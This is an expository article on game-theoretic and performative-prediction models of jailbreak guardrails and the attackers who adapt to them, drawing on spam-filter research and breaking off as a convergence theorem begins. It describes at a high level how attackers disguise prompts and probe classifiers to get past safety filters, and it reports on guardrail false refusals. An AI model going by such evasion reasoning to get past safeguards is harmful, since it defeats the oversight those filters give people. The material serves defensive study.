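# Performative Stability and Stackelberg Games as Models of Jailbreak Guardrails and the Attackers Who Adapt to Them

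## Guardrails, jailbreaks and the two equilibrium concepts

A guardrail is a classifier, separate from a large language model, that screens the prompts the model receives or the answers it gives and blocks harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Attackers notice which of their prompts fail and change them. The company that runs the guardrail sometimes notices which attacks got through and trains a new version in response.

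Two bodies of theory can describe the contest between a guardrail and the attackers who adapt to it. In a Stackelberg game, a defender commits to a classifier while anticipating how attackers will respond. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory that dates from 2020, studies classifiers that change the data they later receive. Its central concept is performative stability, which means that a classifier is already the best one for the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Both theories bear on whether the cycle of attack and retraining ever settles or continues for as long as attackers keep trying.

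### What changes when a guardrail goes live

The survey *SoK* (2025) defines a successful attack as follows. An attacker with a harmful objective G writes a prompt P, and the model returns a response R. With no guardrail, the attack succeeds if a judge finds that R fulfils G. An input guardrail adds the condition that P gets past it, and an output guardrail adds the same condition for R. So the attacker needs wording that looks harmless enough to pass but still conveys the request clearly enough to get a useful answer. These two needs conflict, and most of the mathematics below quantifies that conflict.

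The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers increasingly add guardrails to models they have already trained to refuse harmful requests, and that attackers still succeed at a high rate. One reason to use a separate classifier is that developers can update it faster than the model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training can lag months behind the latest attacks, while a small detector can be updated every week. In practice, many guardrails are not updated after deployment. *DARWIN* (2026) lists LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and several other well-known guard models that developers trained on fixed datasets and then left unchanged.

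Guardrails also block some harmless requests, mostly from people who are not attackers. The usual measure of this problem is the rate of these false refusals. A classifier that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak, but it would also refuse every harmless request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic report that an earlier version of their guardrail refused 0.38% of real traffic, enough to limit its use, and that a later one flagged 0.05%. They are most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on most harmful questions in a domain, because an attacker needs to develop such a technique only once.

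Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight models with downloadable weights 264 harmful prompts, first as plain requests and then rewritten with eleven known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average. It rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but fell for three of the larger ones. The techniques came from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and nobody adjusted them to the model being tested or to its responses. The benchmark therefore measures how well models resist existing attacks when no new defenses are added.

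Jailbreaks change over time. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and did not update it. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate, the share of attacks it missed, rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. This is good evidence that attacks drift, but rather weak evidence that attackers respond to the detector, since Piet and colleagues assume that the attackers in their data did not know about it. Testing for a response requires attackers who face the guardrail directly. *FORK* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers updated an attacker and a guardrail in turn, four times each. Every time, the newly updated attacker beat the current guardrail more often than its predecessor had (37.5% of cases against 35.9%, then 35.9% against 31.2%, then 39.1% against 37.5%). The guardrail improved mostly in the first rounds, and the overall success rate of attacks then stayed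 between about 33% and 38%. These figures come from the 65 cases on which both sides trained, so they describe the dynamics of training and do not estimate performance on new cases. Still, they show the pattern that the theories try to explain, in which both sides keep changing while the overall success rate barely does.

### Best responses and equilibria

Write θ for the classifier that the defender deploys, meaning all its adjustable numbers taken together, and μ for what the attackers do as a group: which words they use, how they disguise a request. The notation comes from Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, whose running example is a spam filter. The defender's expected loss is L(μ, θ) and the attackers' is R(μ, θ). A best response is the action that serves a player best, given what the other player has done:

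- attackers' best response to θ: the μ that minimises R(μ, θ)
- defender's best response to μ: the θ that minimises L(μ, θ)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (μ, θ) in which each is a best response to the other. Neither player gains by changing alone.

In a Stackelberg game one player, the leader, moves first, and the other, the follower, observes the move and best-responds. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard way of solving such a game, backward induction. Work out the follower's reply to every possible first move, and then pick the first move whose reply leaves the leader best off. With the defender leading, that is

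- Stackelberg equilibrium: the θ that minimises L(attackers' best response to θ, θ)

Here θ appears twice, once as the classifier and once as what attackers react to. A defender looking for a best response varies θ while holding μ fixed, whereas a defender who leads varies θ and lets μ change in response. When best responses are unique, a defender who leads does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, because the defender could commit to the Nash classifier and receive the Nash reply.

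### Performative risk, the optimum and the stable point

Performative prediction starts from the data and doesn't have to model the players. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) founded the field in *Performative Prediction*, with the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of the prediction, and thereby makes default more likely. Their main device is a response map D(θ) (they call it a distribution map), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying each classifier θ. For a guardrail, D(θ) is the distribution of all prompts, from both attackers and ordinary users, that arrive once θ is running.

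The map depends only on the current classifier, so in the theory a classifier deployed in March and again in October receives the same prompts both times. This may be tolerable for loan applicants, but it is a strong assumption for jailbreaks, since a technique published in between remains available when the old classifier is redeployed.

The sensitivity ε is the most the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the classifier. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance probability mass would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is zero, nobody reacts to the classifier and the problem is ordinary machine learning.

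Now let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of classifier θ on data from distribution D. The performative risk of a classifier is its loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

- PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The performative optimum is the classifier with the lowest performative risk:

- θ(opt) minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

And a performatively stable point is a classifier that has the lowest loss of all on the data it itself produces:

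- θ(stable) minimises Risk(θ, D(θ(stable))) over all θ

In the last line, the data stay fixed while θ varies, which makes a stable point easy to check. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how a defender can collect data under the current classifier, fit the best classifier to them, and see whether it improves on the current one. If it does not, the defender has no incentive to deviate. The survey compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected at such a point never contradict the classifier, even though a much better one may exist. The optimum has no such test, because certifying it would require knowing how every other classifier would perform on the data it would have produced, and those classifiers were never deployed, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains.

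Stable points are where retraining stops, if it stops. Repeated retraining means fitting a new classifier each round to the data that the last one produced:

- θ(next) minimises Risk(θ, D(θ(now))) over all θ

Practitioners constantly retrain their classifiers and tend to regard it as a chore. Perdomo and colleagues write that retraining is commonly seen as a "cat and mouse game of chasing a moving target", and propose seeing it instead as a process that can bring the classifier to an equilibrium.

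### The same attackers, two kinds of defender

If the response map comes from attackers who best-respond, then D(θ) is the data that their best response to θ generates, and Risk(θ, D(θ)) equals L(attackers' best response to θ, θ). The same θ minimises both, so the performative optimum is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the defender leading. Perdomo and colleagues equate the two for strategic classification, the study of people who alter their own features to get a better verdict from a classifier. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) repeats the point.

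A stable classifier and the attackers' best response to it form a Nash equilibrium. The attackers have no reason to change, and neither does the defender, whose classifier is already the best on the data those attackers generate. In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han (2026) prove that stable points and Nash equilibria are equivalent for a variant in which the defender minimises an objective subject to a cap on how often the classifier may fail, and they apply it to jailbreak guardrails.

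Performative stability and the Stackelberg game differ in how the defender behaves, though the attackers may be exactly the same in both. The Stackelberg defender anticipates the attackers' response when choosing a classifier, while the defender in performative stability waits for the response and retrains on it, round after round. Miller and colleagues draw the same distinction between anticipating performative effects and retraining "myopically".

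The two equilibrium concepts are easy to confuse. An appendix to the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues correctly maps the leader's action to the classifier and the follower's reply to the response map, but then describes the leader's solution as a Nash equilibrium, where no player has reason to deviate if nobody else changes their action. This is not true in general, because a performative optimum need not be the best response to the distribution it induces, as *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) notes. A leader who could move again after the attackers had moved would often want to. The appendix's claim would hold if the follower's "action" were redefined as a complete plan with a reply to every classifier the leader might pick, but the example below is a counterexample under the ordinary definition, which the appendix itself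 gives.

Treating the problem as a Stackelberg game also requires attackers who have something to optimise. A response map can equally describe people who copy prompts from a forum without much idea why they work. There would still be a performative optimum, and perhaps a stable point, but no follower in the game theorist's sense. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) therefore states the link conditionally. The optimum can be thought of as a Stackelberg equilibrium if D(θ) is thought of as a best response under some utility function, even one that nobody has specified.

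### A filter with one feature

Let a guardrail look at a single suspicious feature of a prompt, say the amount of role-play framing, and give it a weight θ between 0 and 1. Let z be the level of the feature in the attackers' prompts, relative to ordinary prompts, so that z = 0 means an ordinary amount. Left to themselves, attackers would use the level a. They choose z to minimise

θz + (z − a)²/(2ε)

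The first term is the trouble the filter gives them, which grows with the weight and with the level. The second is the cost of disguise, of moving away from the wording that works best on the model. The cost is real: Cunningham and colleagues found that the disguises attackers used against their guardrail tended to make the model's answers worse. When ε is large, disguise is cheap. Setting the slope in z to zero gives θ + (z − a)/ε = 0, and so

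z = a − εθ

Each extra unit of weight lowers the level by ε, so the ε in the attackers' cost is also the sensitivity of the response map. Perdomo and colleagues derive a response of the same form for loan applicants who adjust their finances to suit a bank's model.

The defender's loss is

½(θ − z)² + ½λθ²

where the first term penalises a weight that does not match what attacks look like, and the second stands for harm to ordinary users, who sometimes write role-play too. With z fixed, the slope in θ is (θ − z) + λθ, and setting it to zero gives θ = z/(1 + λ). Put in the attackers' reply to the current filter and the result is the rule for retraining:

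θ(next) = (a − εθ)/(1 + λ)

A stable point is a θ that the rule returns unchanged, which makes it a/(1 + λ + ε).

A defender who leads does the substitution first. With z = a − εθ already inside the loss, the performative risk is ½((1 + ε)θ − a)² + ½λθ², and its minimum lies at

θ(opt) = (1 + ε)a/((1 + ε)² + λ)

If ε is zero, both formulas give a/(1 + λ), as they should when nobody reacts.

With a = λ = 1 and ε = 0.5, attackers sit at z = 1 before there is any filter, and the best filter for that data has weight 0.5. Repeatedly deploying the filter and retraining it on the attackers' response moves the weight to 0.375, then 0.406, then 0.398. The weight converges to the stable point at 0.4, and its distance from that point shrinks to a quarter of its previous size each round. The leader's optimal weight is 0.462, which gives a loss of 0.154, compared with 0.160 at the stable point.

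The gap is small, but retraining ends at a worse filter than the one it started from, even though every round lowered the loss on the data in hand. The original filter, with weight 0.5, has a loss of only 0.156 once attackers have adjusted to it.

If disguise is six times easier (ε = 3), the stable point is 0.2 and the leader's optimum is 0.235, but retraining reaches neither. When the weight is 0.5, attackers remove so much of the feature that their prompts contain less of it than ordinary ones do (z = −0.5). The best fit to that data would be a negative weight, but the weight cannot go below 0, so retraining sets it to 0 and the filter ignores the feature. Attackers then go back to z = 1, the next retraining returns the weight to 0.5, and the filter alternates between 0.5 and 0 forever. Every starting weight except exactly 0.2 leads to this cycle.

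| | Weight θ | Attackers' level z | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5, stable point | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.160 |
| ε = 0.5, leader's optimum | 0.462 | 0.769 | 0.154 |
| ε = 3, stable point | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.040 |
| ε = 3, leader's optimum | 0.235 | 0.294 | 0.029 |
| ε = 3, repeated retraining | 0.5, then 0 | −0.5, then 1 | 0.625, then 0.500 |

In this model, retraining converges when ε is below 1 + λ, a special case of a general theorem by Perdomo and colleagues. A stable prediction can exist even when retraining fails to converge, but sometimes there is none. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no prediction is stable because the outcome jumps at the threshold and never equals the prediction. An optimal prediction still exists, at ½.

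The example shows how the two equilibria differ, but the sizes of its losses are not useful for estimating harm. The losses are lower at ε = 3 than at ε = 0.5, which would be strange for real jailbreaks because it would mean that the defender does better when attackers adapt more easily. This happens because the loss is lower when the weight fits the feature, and it does not count the harmful answers that get through once attackers have switched to another feature.

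### What retraining leaves out

The reason they come apart shows up in the slope of the performative risk. Changing θ changes the loss in two ways, and the slope is their sum. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write it in general form; for the filter it is

slope of PR = [(θ − z) + λθ] + [ε(θ − z)]

The first bracket is the change in loss on fixed data, and it is the only one that retraining uses. The second is the change in loss that comes from the data moving. The loss changes with z at the rate −(θ − z), and z changes with θ at the rate −ε, so the product is ε(θ − z).

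At the stable point, with ε = 0.5, the weight is 0.4 and z is 0.8. The first bracket is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, so retraining stops there. The second is 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2. The true slope is therefore negative, and increasing the weight slightly would lower the loss, but the defender could not discover this from the current data.

At the leader's optimum the brackets are +0.154 and −0.154, so the slope is zero. A defender who looked only at current data would see the first number, conclude that the filter was too harsh, and retrain to a weight of 0.385. The loss would fall from 0.154 to 0.148 until the attackers adapted, then rise to 0.163. Further retraining would bring the weight back to 0.4. So the leader's filter is not a best response to the data it produces, and the pair it forms with the attackers' reply is not a Nash equilibrium. This is why the definition of a Stackelberg game says that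 the leader "commits". The defender keeps the advantage of leading only by declining changes that look like improvements on current data, which a company with an automatic retraining pipeline in effect never does.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the performative risk in the same way, into learning, which means doing well on the current data, and steering, which means changing the data so that they are easier to predict. Raising the weight from the stable 0.4 to the leader's 0.462 increases the filter's risk on the old data by 0.004, but steering lowers the risk by 0.010 because the heavier weight leads attackers to use less of the feature.

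Jagadeesan and colleagues define performative regret as the total, over successive deployments, of how much more the defender loses than it would have lost at the optimum. A procedure that settles at a suboptimal stable point keeps adding the same gap in loss to its regret every round. For the filter, that gap is 0.006.

A difference of 0.006 might be acceptable if it means not having to predict anyone's response, but the difference may not stay small. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the stable point is the worst classifier available. The data sit at z = εθ and the loss is −θz + ½θ², with θ between −1 and 1. Retraining multiplies θ by ε each round, so with ε = 0.75 it shrinks towards 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at exactly 0. Someone watching the retraining would see no sign of a problem, because it converges quickly to the best classifier for its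 data, yet every other choice of θ would have done better.

Izzo and colleagues give a milder example in which the loss is zθ and the data have mean a₁θ + a₀. The stable point is −a₀/a₁, which is twice the optimum. Its performative risk is zero, the same as for a model that ignores the data and sets θ = 0. For suitable values of a₀ and a₁, full retraining does not reach the stable point and instead jumps back and forth between the two ends of the permitted range.

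Their remedy is to estimate the missing part of the slope from past deployments. The defender deploys a few classifiers, records how the data moved as the parameters changed, and uses the change in the data divided by the change in the parameters in the second bracket. In the one-feature filter, two deployments are enough. The weight 0.5 brought z = 0.75 and the weight 0.375 brought z = 0.8125, so the ratio is 0.0625/(−0.125) = −0.5, which is −ε, and the defender can go straight to 0.462. The method is less promising for a real guardrail. It needs at least as many past deployments as the classifier has parameters, and a guardrail that is itself a language model can have billions. It also needs attackers who respond to each version promptly and in the same way every time. Otherwise, the ratio also includes the effect of whatever they learned between deployments.

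The other way to get the second bracket is to assume what attackers want and what they lose by disguising their attacks, then derive their reply, as the filter example did in one line. Researchers who modelled spam filtering as a game did this before the term "performative prediction" was coined.

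## Spam filters modelled as games against spammers

Email providers faced attackers who adapt long before chatbots existed. Simple statistical filters worked well at first. Spammers then learned to add innocent words to their messages and to break up suspicious words with punctuation, and once filters caught these tricks, spammers found others. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this contest as a game between a filter and a spammer. Earlier machine learning methods allowed for data that change over time, but not for changes that depend on the classifier itself.

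### Looking one move ahead

The filter in this game is a naive Bayes classifier. It gives each word a score, which is high if the word is more common in spam than in legitimate mail. It then adds up the scores in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer earns a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and pays for every change to it. For each message the filter would block, the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the message would earn.

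The defender then works out what spam will look like after these changes. The probability that a spam message arrives in the form x′ is the sum of the probabilities of all the originals that end up as x′:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer turns into x′ or, if x = x′, leaves alone

The adjusted filter weighs this against the probability of x′ in legitimate mail, which the spammer cannot alter.

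The spammer assumes that the filter was trained without accounting for spammers. The defender assumes that the spammer will best-respond to that filter, and picks the best reply. The defender does not consider how the spammer would respond to the adjusted filter, so the result is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. It is closer to a single round of repeated retraining, except that the defender calculates the new data in advance. With the one-feature filter above, the defender would move the weight from 0.5 to 0.375 and stop.

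Dalvi and colleagues did not compute an equilibrium, for two reasons. The number of possible filters grows doubly exponentially with the number of features, which makes the calculation infeasible in general. An equilibrium also assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which they thought highly unrealistic.

They tested the adjusted filter on two email collections with ten-fold cross-validation, which tests the filter on each tenth of the mail in turn after training it on the rest. The test mail was therefore no newer than the training mail, and the spammer was their own algorithm, which behaved exactly as the adjusted filter assumed. One collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many spam messages got through when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

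| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not tested |
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding up to 200 characters' worth of words | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adjusted filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages, with none in two of the three cases and one in the third, compared with two for the ordinary filter. Dalvi and colleagues explain that spammers rarely send spam unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate.

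That explanation points to a serious weakness in the adjusted filter. If disguising a message is worthwhile for a spammer, the formula assigns zero probability to the spammer sending it undisguised, so the filter lets the original through. In the word-adding test, disguise was worthwhile for all 387 messages that the ordinary filter had caught. The formula implies that the adjusted filter would let all of them through if the spammer stopped disguising them, so a defender who anticipated this response would not deploy it.

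The game also assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter exactly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it. They found efficient ways to do this for linear filters, so an attacker who at first knows little about such a filter may soon learn enough to evade it.

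### The filter as Stackelberg leader

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models a game in which the defender moves first and email senders respond. The model combines all senders, both spammers and legitimate ones, into a single player.

Let xᵢ be the features of the i-th message in the training data, zᵢ its features after the sender has changed it, and yᵢ its label, spam or legitimate. The filter computes the score θ·zᵢ, the weighted sum of the features, and blocks the message if the score is positive. If all messages count equally, the two costs are

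- defender: average of ℓ(θ·zᵢ, yᵢ) + ½λ‖θ‖²
- senders: average of g(θ·zᵢ) + ½ρ × average of ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The loss ℓ penalises wrong verdicts, and λ penalises large weights to keep the filter from overfitting the training data. The loss g rises with the score, because senders want their messages delivered whatever they contain. The number ρ sets the penalty for changing a message, which grows with the square of the distance between the old and new features.

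These costs conflict, but one is not the negative of the other. As Brückner and Scheffer point out, a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam and block almost no legitimate mail.

The defender's problem has two levels:

- choose θ to minimise the defender's cost at (θ, z(θ))
- where z(θ) minimises the senders' cost for that θ

If the senders have several equally good replies, the defender plans for the one that is worst for the filter. Such problems are hard because testing each candidate filter means solving a second optimisation problem to find the senders' reply. They are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. When only some messages are possible, a tiny change in the filter can also make the senders' reply change direction abruptly, so the defender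 cannot rely on gradients to improve the filter.

The quadratic cost avoids much of this. Suppose that g is smooth and convex and that senders can reach any point in the feature space. For a given filter, each message then has exactly one best reply, and setting the slope of the senders' cost to zero gives

zᵢ = xᵢ − (1/ρ) g′(θ·zᵢ) θ

Senders shift every message in the direction opposite to the filter's weights. Even if a message has hundreds of thousands of features, their response is therefore a single number, the distance the message moves. Brückner and Scheffer put these distances into the defender's problem as ordinary equations, which standard software can handle, although the software may stop at a local optimum.

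If g is linear, the reply becomes zᵢ = xᵢ − θ/ρ. This matches the attackers' reply in the one-feature filter, z = a − εθ, with ε = 1/ρ. The Stackelberg filter then reduces to a known type of classifier that keeps a wider safety margin around spam than around legitimate mail.

The model assumes that senders can reach every point, which is false for email because a word is either present or absent. It therefore gives spammers more freedom than they have. It does correctly show legitimate senders changing their messages far less than spammers do, although this behavior was not built in. At one setting of ρ, senders added 14.6 words to the average spam message and deleted 17.6, but added only 1.4 words to the average legitimate message and deleted 1.6. Legitimate senders and the defender both want the mail to arrive, so legitimate senders have little reason to change anything.

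### When both sides move at once

In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) used the same cost functions but had the defender and the senders choose simultaneously. They wanted to know when the resulting game has only one Nash equilibrium. If there are two, the defender may prepare for one while the spammers play the other, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for either side.

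At least one equilibrium exists if both losses are smooth and convex, the penalties on weights and on changes to messages are strongly convex, and each side chooses from a closed, bounded, convex set. The equilibrium is unique if, in addition, the two losses have the same curvature and the penalties are large enough relative to the losses. In their version of logistic regression with equally weighted messages, the last condition reduces to λρ ≥ 1. Since 1/ρ corresponds to the sensitivity ε, this means roughly that λ must be at least ε. The condition is therefore harder to meet when spammers can disguise messages easily, which also made it harder for retraining to settle in the one-feature filter.

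*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gave an earlier uniqueness theorem, but Kanzow found an error in the proof, and the 2012 paper replaced the theorem. The new conditions are sufficient but apparently not necessary. When the three researchers violated the bound by a factor of up to four, their algorithms still reached the same equilibrium from every random start. With larger violations, some runs failed or moved toward different equilibria.

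The choice of game depends mainly on what spammers know. Brückner and Scheffer argue for the Stackelberg model because a Nash filter is safe only if spammers also play the equilibrium, the equilibrium is unique, and spammers cannot learn about the filter before they write their messages. The last condition often fails, because spammers can send test messages and see which ones arrive. Brückner and colleagues argue, however, that assuming spammers have full knowledge is usually too pessimistic, because email providers do not publish their security measures. Jailbreakers are in a similar position. They rarely see a guardrail's weights but can usually send it prompts, so the Stackelberg model fits better when attackers are persistent and the Nash model when they are not.

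### Tests on later email

Both papers used the same four collections of email: 169,612 messages from an email provider (2007–2010), 128,117 from mailing lists and a spam trap (1999–2006), 108,178 from the researchers' own accounts (2005–2010), and 75,496 from a public collection (about three months of 2007). Unlike Dalvi and colleagues, the researchers trained on old mail and tested on newer mail. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000, then used it to classify the rest in chronological order.

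Each filter's score is its F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are really spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. Dividing each collection's test mail into 20 consecutive blocks gave 80 comparisons for every pair of filters. The table shows how often each game-based filter in the 2011 paper did significantly better, then significantly worse, than a rival. The support vector machine and logistic regression are standard classifiers that do not model the spammer.

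| Filter | Against support vector machine | Against logistic regression | Against Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic loss for senders | 69 : 6 | 57 : 5 | 16 : 14 |
| Stackelberg, linear loss for senders | 54 : 6 | 48 : 6 | 17 : 33 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case senders | 50 : 8 | 29 : 0 | 2 : 57 |
| Nash logistic regression | 72 : 0 | 72 : 0 | – |

Taking the spammer into account clearly helped, but moving first brought no measurable further benefit. The best Stackelberg filter and the Nash filter performed almost equally well, and the Nash filter had the better record against the standard classifiers. The 2012 paper did not include a Stackelberg filter among its baselines. In its tests, Nash logistic regression beat ordinary logistic regression in 59 comparisons and lost in 5, and a Nash support vector machine beat the ordinary version in 65 and lost in 2.

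In a more artificial experiment in the 2012 paper, Brückner and colleagues altered the email provider's messages as the Nash equilibrium predicts. The F-measure of ordinary logistic regression fell from 0.957 to 0.912, while the Nash filter scored 0.925. On unaltered mail, however, the Nash filter scored only 0.924, which was 0.033 below logistic regression and more than twice its 0.013 advantage on altered mail. On the other three collections, the Nash filter scored 0.006 to 0.018 higher than logistic regression under attack and 0.001 to 0.017 lower without one.

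The spammers in these collections had never faced the filters under test. They were responding to whatever filters email providers used at the time. The chronological results therefore show that modelling spammers' incentives helps to predict how spam will drift, but they cannot show that either equilibrium describes what would happen after deployment. The game-based filters had almost no advantage on the three-month collection, where spam had little time to change. Their advantage also shrank as the training set grew.

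The penalty ρ for disguising spam was also hard to estimate. Brückner and colleagues tried using mail slightly newer than the training data, but changing ρ had almost no effect on performance there, although it mattered considerably on the later test mail. They eventually set it by hand. A defender who wants to anticipate attackers needs to know what they lose by disguising their messages, and may learn very little about that from data collected before the attack.

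### When the attackers' gain is the defender's loss

The stable point and the leader's optimum differ in general, but they coincide in a zero-sum game, where whatever the attackers gain the defender loses. In the earlier notation, attackers choose μ to maximise L(μ, θ), so the performative risk PR(θ) is the largest loss that attackers can cause when the defender deploys θ. Take a stable classifier θ* and the attackers' best response to it, μ*. For any other classifier θ,

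PR(θ) ≥ L(μ*, θ) ≥ L(μ*, θ*) = PR(θ*)

The first step holds because the attackers' best response to θ does at least as much damage as μ*, and the second because θ* is the best classifier for the data μ* produces. No classifier has a lower performative risk than θ*, so a defender who could anticipate the attackers would choose it too. If L is continuous, convex in θ and concave in μ, and both sides choose from closed, bounded, convex sets, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees such a pair exists.

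The two-part slope of the performative risk gives the same result. Retraining omits the part proportional to the rate at which the loss changes as the data move. This rate is zero at the attackers' best response, because the attackers would already have made any small move that raised the loss. The omitted part is therefore zero, so retraining stops only where the full slope is zero.

Few defenders play an exactly zero-sum game, since they also care about false refusals. If the penalty for false refusals depends on θ but not on what attackers do, it leaves the attackers' best response unchanged and adds nothing to the ignored part of the slope. The attackers' own effort is different, because it lowers their payoff without raising the defender's.

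The one-feature filter, whose attackers reply with z = a − εθ, shows both cases. Suppose first that the defender gains everything the attackers lose, both through trouble from the filter and through the cost of disguise, and also pays ½λθ² for false refusals:

L = −θz − (z − a)²/(2ε) + ½λθ²

With z fixed, the best weight is z/λ, so the stable point is a/(λ + ε). Substituting the attackers' reply gives PR(θ) = −aθ + ½(λ + ε)θ², and its minimum is also at a/(λ + ε).

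Now suppose that the defender gets no benefit from the effort attackers waste on disguise, so the middle term drops out. That term never affected retraining, so the stable point stays where it was. The performative risk becomes −aθ + ½(λ + 2ε)θ², and the optimum moves to a/(λ + 2ε). With a = λ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the stable weight is 0.667 and the optimal weight is 0.5. Retraining now sets the weight too high, whereas it set the weight too low under the loss in the original example, so the direction of the error depends on what the defender counts as a loss.

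If attackers can change a message freely up to a fixed limit but not beyond it, effort does not affect their choices and the game stays zero-sum. Brückner and Scheffer's worst-case filter makes this assumption, which reduces the two-level problem to a single minimax problem. It was the weakest of their three filters. It did worse than the version with logistic loss in 48 comparisons and better in 9, which suggests that spammers are poorly described as trying to do the filter as much damage as possible. If the same is true of jailbreakers, who want answers and have limited patience, retraining a guardrail would not in general lead to the leader's optimum.

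### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a standard way of making classifiers robust, especially image classifiers. It alternates between finding the small input changes that most increase the model's loss and updating the model on the changed inputs. Kehrenberg and colleagues state in their 2026 survey that this is equivalent to repeated gradient descent, a variant of repeated retraining that takes one small step down the slope of the loss each round instead of fitting a new classifier from scratch. They add that repeated gradient descent can only find the stable point, because it uses only the part of the slope calculated with the data held fixed.

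The equivalence is correct if the model takes one step per round, but adversarial training also descends the performative risk itself. Its attacker maximises the model's loss within a hard limit, so the game is zero-sum and the missing part of the slope is zero. For this kind of attacker, the survey's distinction between methods that seek the stable point and methods that seek the optimum disappears.

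If the model is almost fully refitted each round, the equivalence fails and training may not converge. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) analyses a zero-sum game between a linear classifier and an attacker who can shift every feature by a limited amount. Some features are only weakly related to the correct label, and the attacker can shift them far enough to reverse the relationship. If the classifier gives such a feature positive weight, the attacker reverses the relationship, and the next refit makes the weight zero or negative. The attacker then shifts the feature the other way. With enough such features, refitting never converges, even though every Nash equilibrium of the game has the same classifier, which ignores these features.

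Balcan and colleagues trained a classifier in alternating rounds on synthetic data with 2,000 features. It was 100% accurate on unaltered data, but its guaranteed accuracy under the permitted shifts was 0%. A classifier they trained by solving the minimax problem directly scored 70% on both measures. On images of handwritten digits, adversarial training with one gradient step per round was about as robust as the direct solution. A second step per round lowered its robustness by about 10 percentage points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20.

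The zero-sum argument proves that a stable point is optimal, but their game shows that an optimum may not be stable. Once the classifier ignores the weak features, the attacker has no reason to prefer one shift of them to another. The equilibrium holds only if the attacker happens to shift them by exactly enough to make them uninformative. If the attacker leaves them unchanged, they become informative again, and the classifier gives them weight at the next refit.

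### Convergence

Stackelberg and Nash models of spam filtering each define an equilibrium, but they don't imply that a provider who retrains on incoming spam will reach it. In the zero-sum version of the one-feature filter, with a = λ = 1 and ε = 3, the stable point and the leader's optimum are both 0.25. Yet if the weight must stay between 0 and 1, full retraining from a weight of 0 moves it to 1, then back to 0, and repeats this cycle forever. Small gradient steps would reach 0.25, so the failure comes from how the defender updates the filter, not from the equilibrium.

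The algorithms that Brückner and colleagues use converge when their conditions hold, but they are calculations done before deployment. They use both sides' cost functions and adjust the filter and the spam together in carefully chosen steps, which real spammers do not follow. The theorems cover a single play of the game, and the researchers write that if the defender can add each attack to the training data and update the filter, the situation is better modelled as the same simultaneous game played repeatedly.

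Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated play. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model to imitate the current filter and attacked the imitation, and the defender then adjusted the filter to the attack. The game never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. This happened because the spammer added innocent-looking words to messages, and once those words were common in spam, they stopped making a message look innocent. The spammer then switched to other words, and the first set became rare in spam again, which made it useful for the next attack.

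## Credit scoring and the conditions under which retraining settles

Retraining never settled in the spam game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated. The one-feature filter converges or alternates depending on how easily attackers can disguise their prompts. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles under certain conditions. They tested this on credit scoring, but the theorem covers any classifier and response map that meet its assumptions.

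### The convergence theorem

The theorem depends on the sensitivity ε of the response map and on two numbers that describe the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as the defender adjusts θ.

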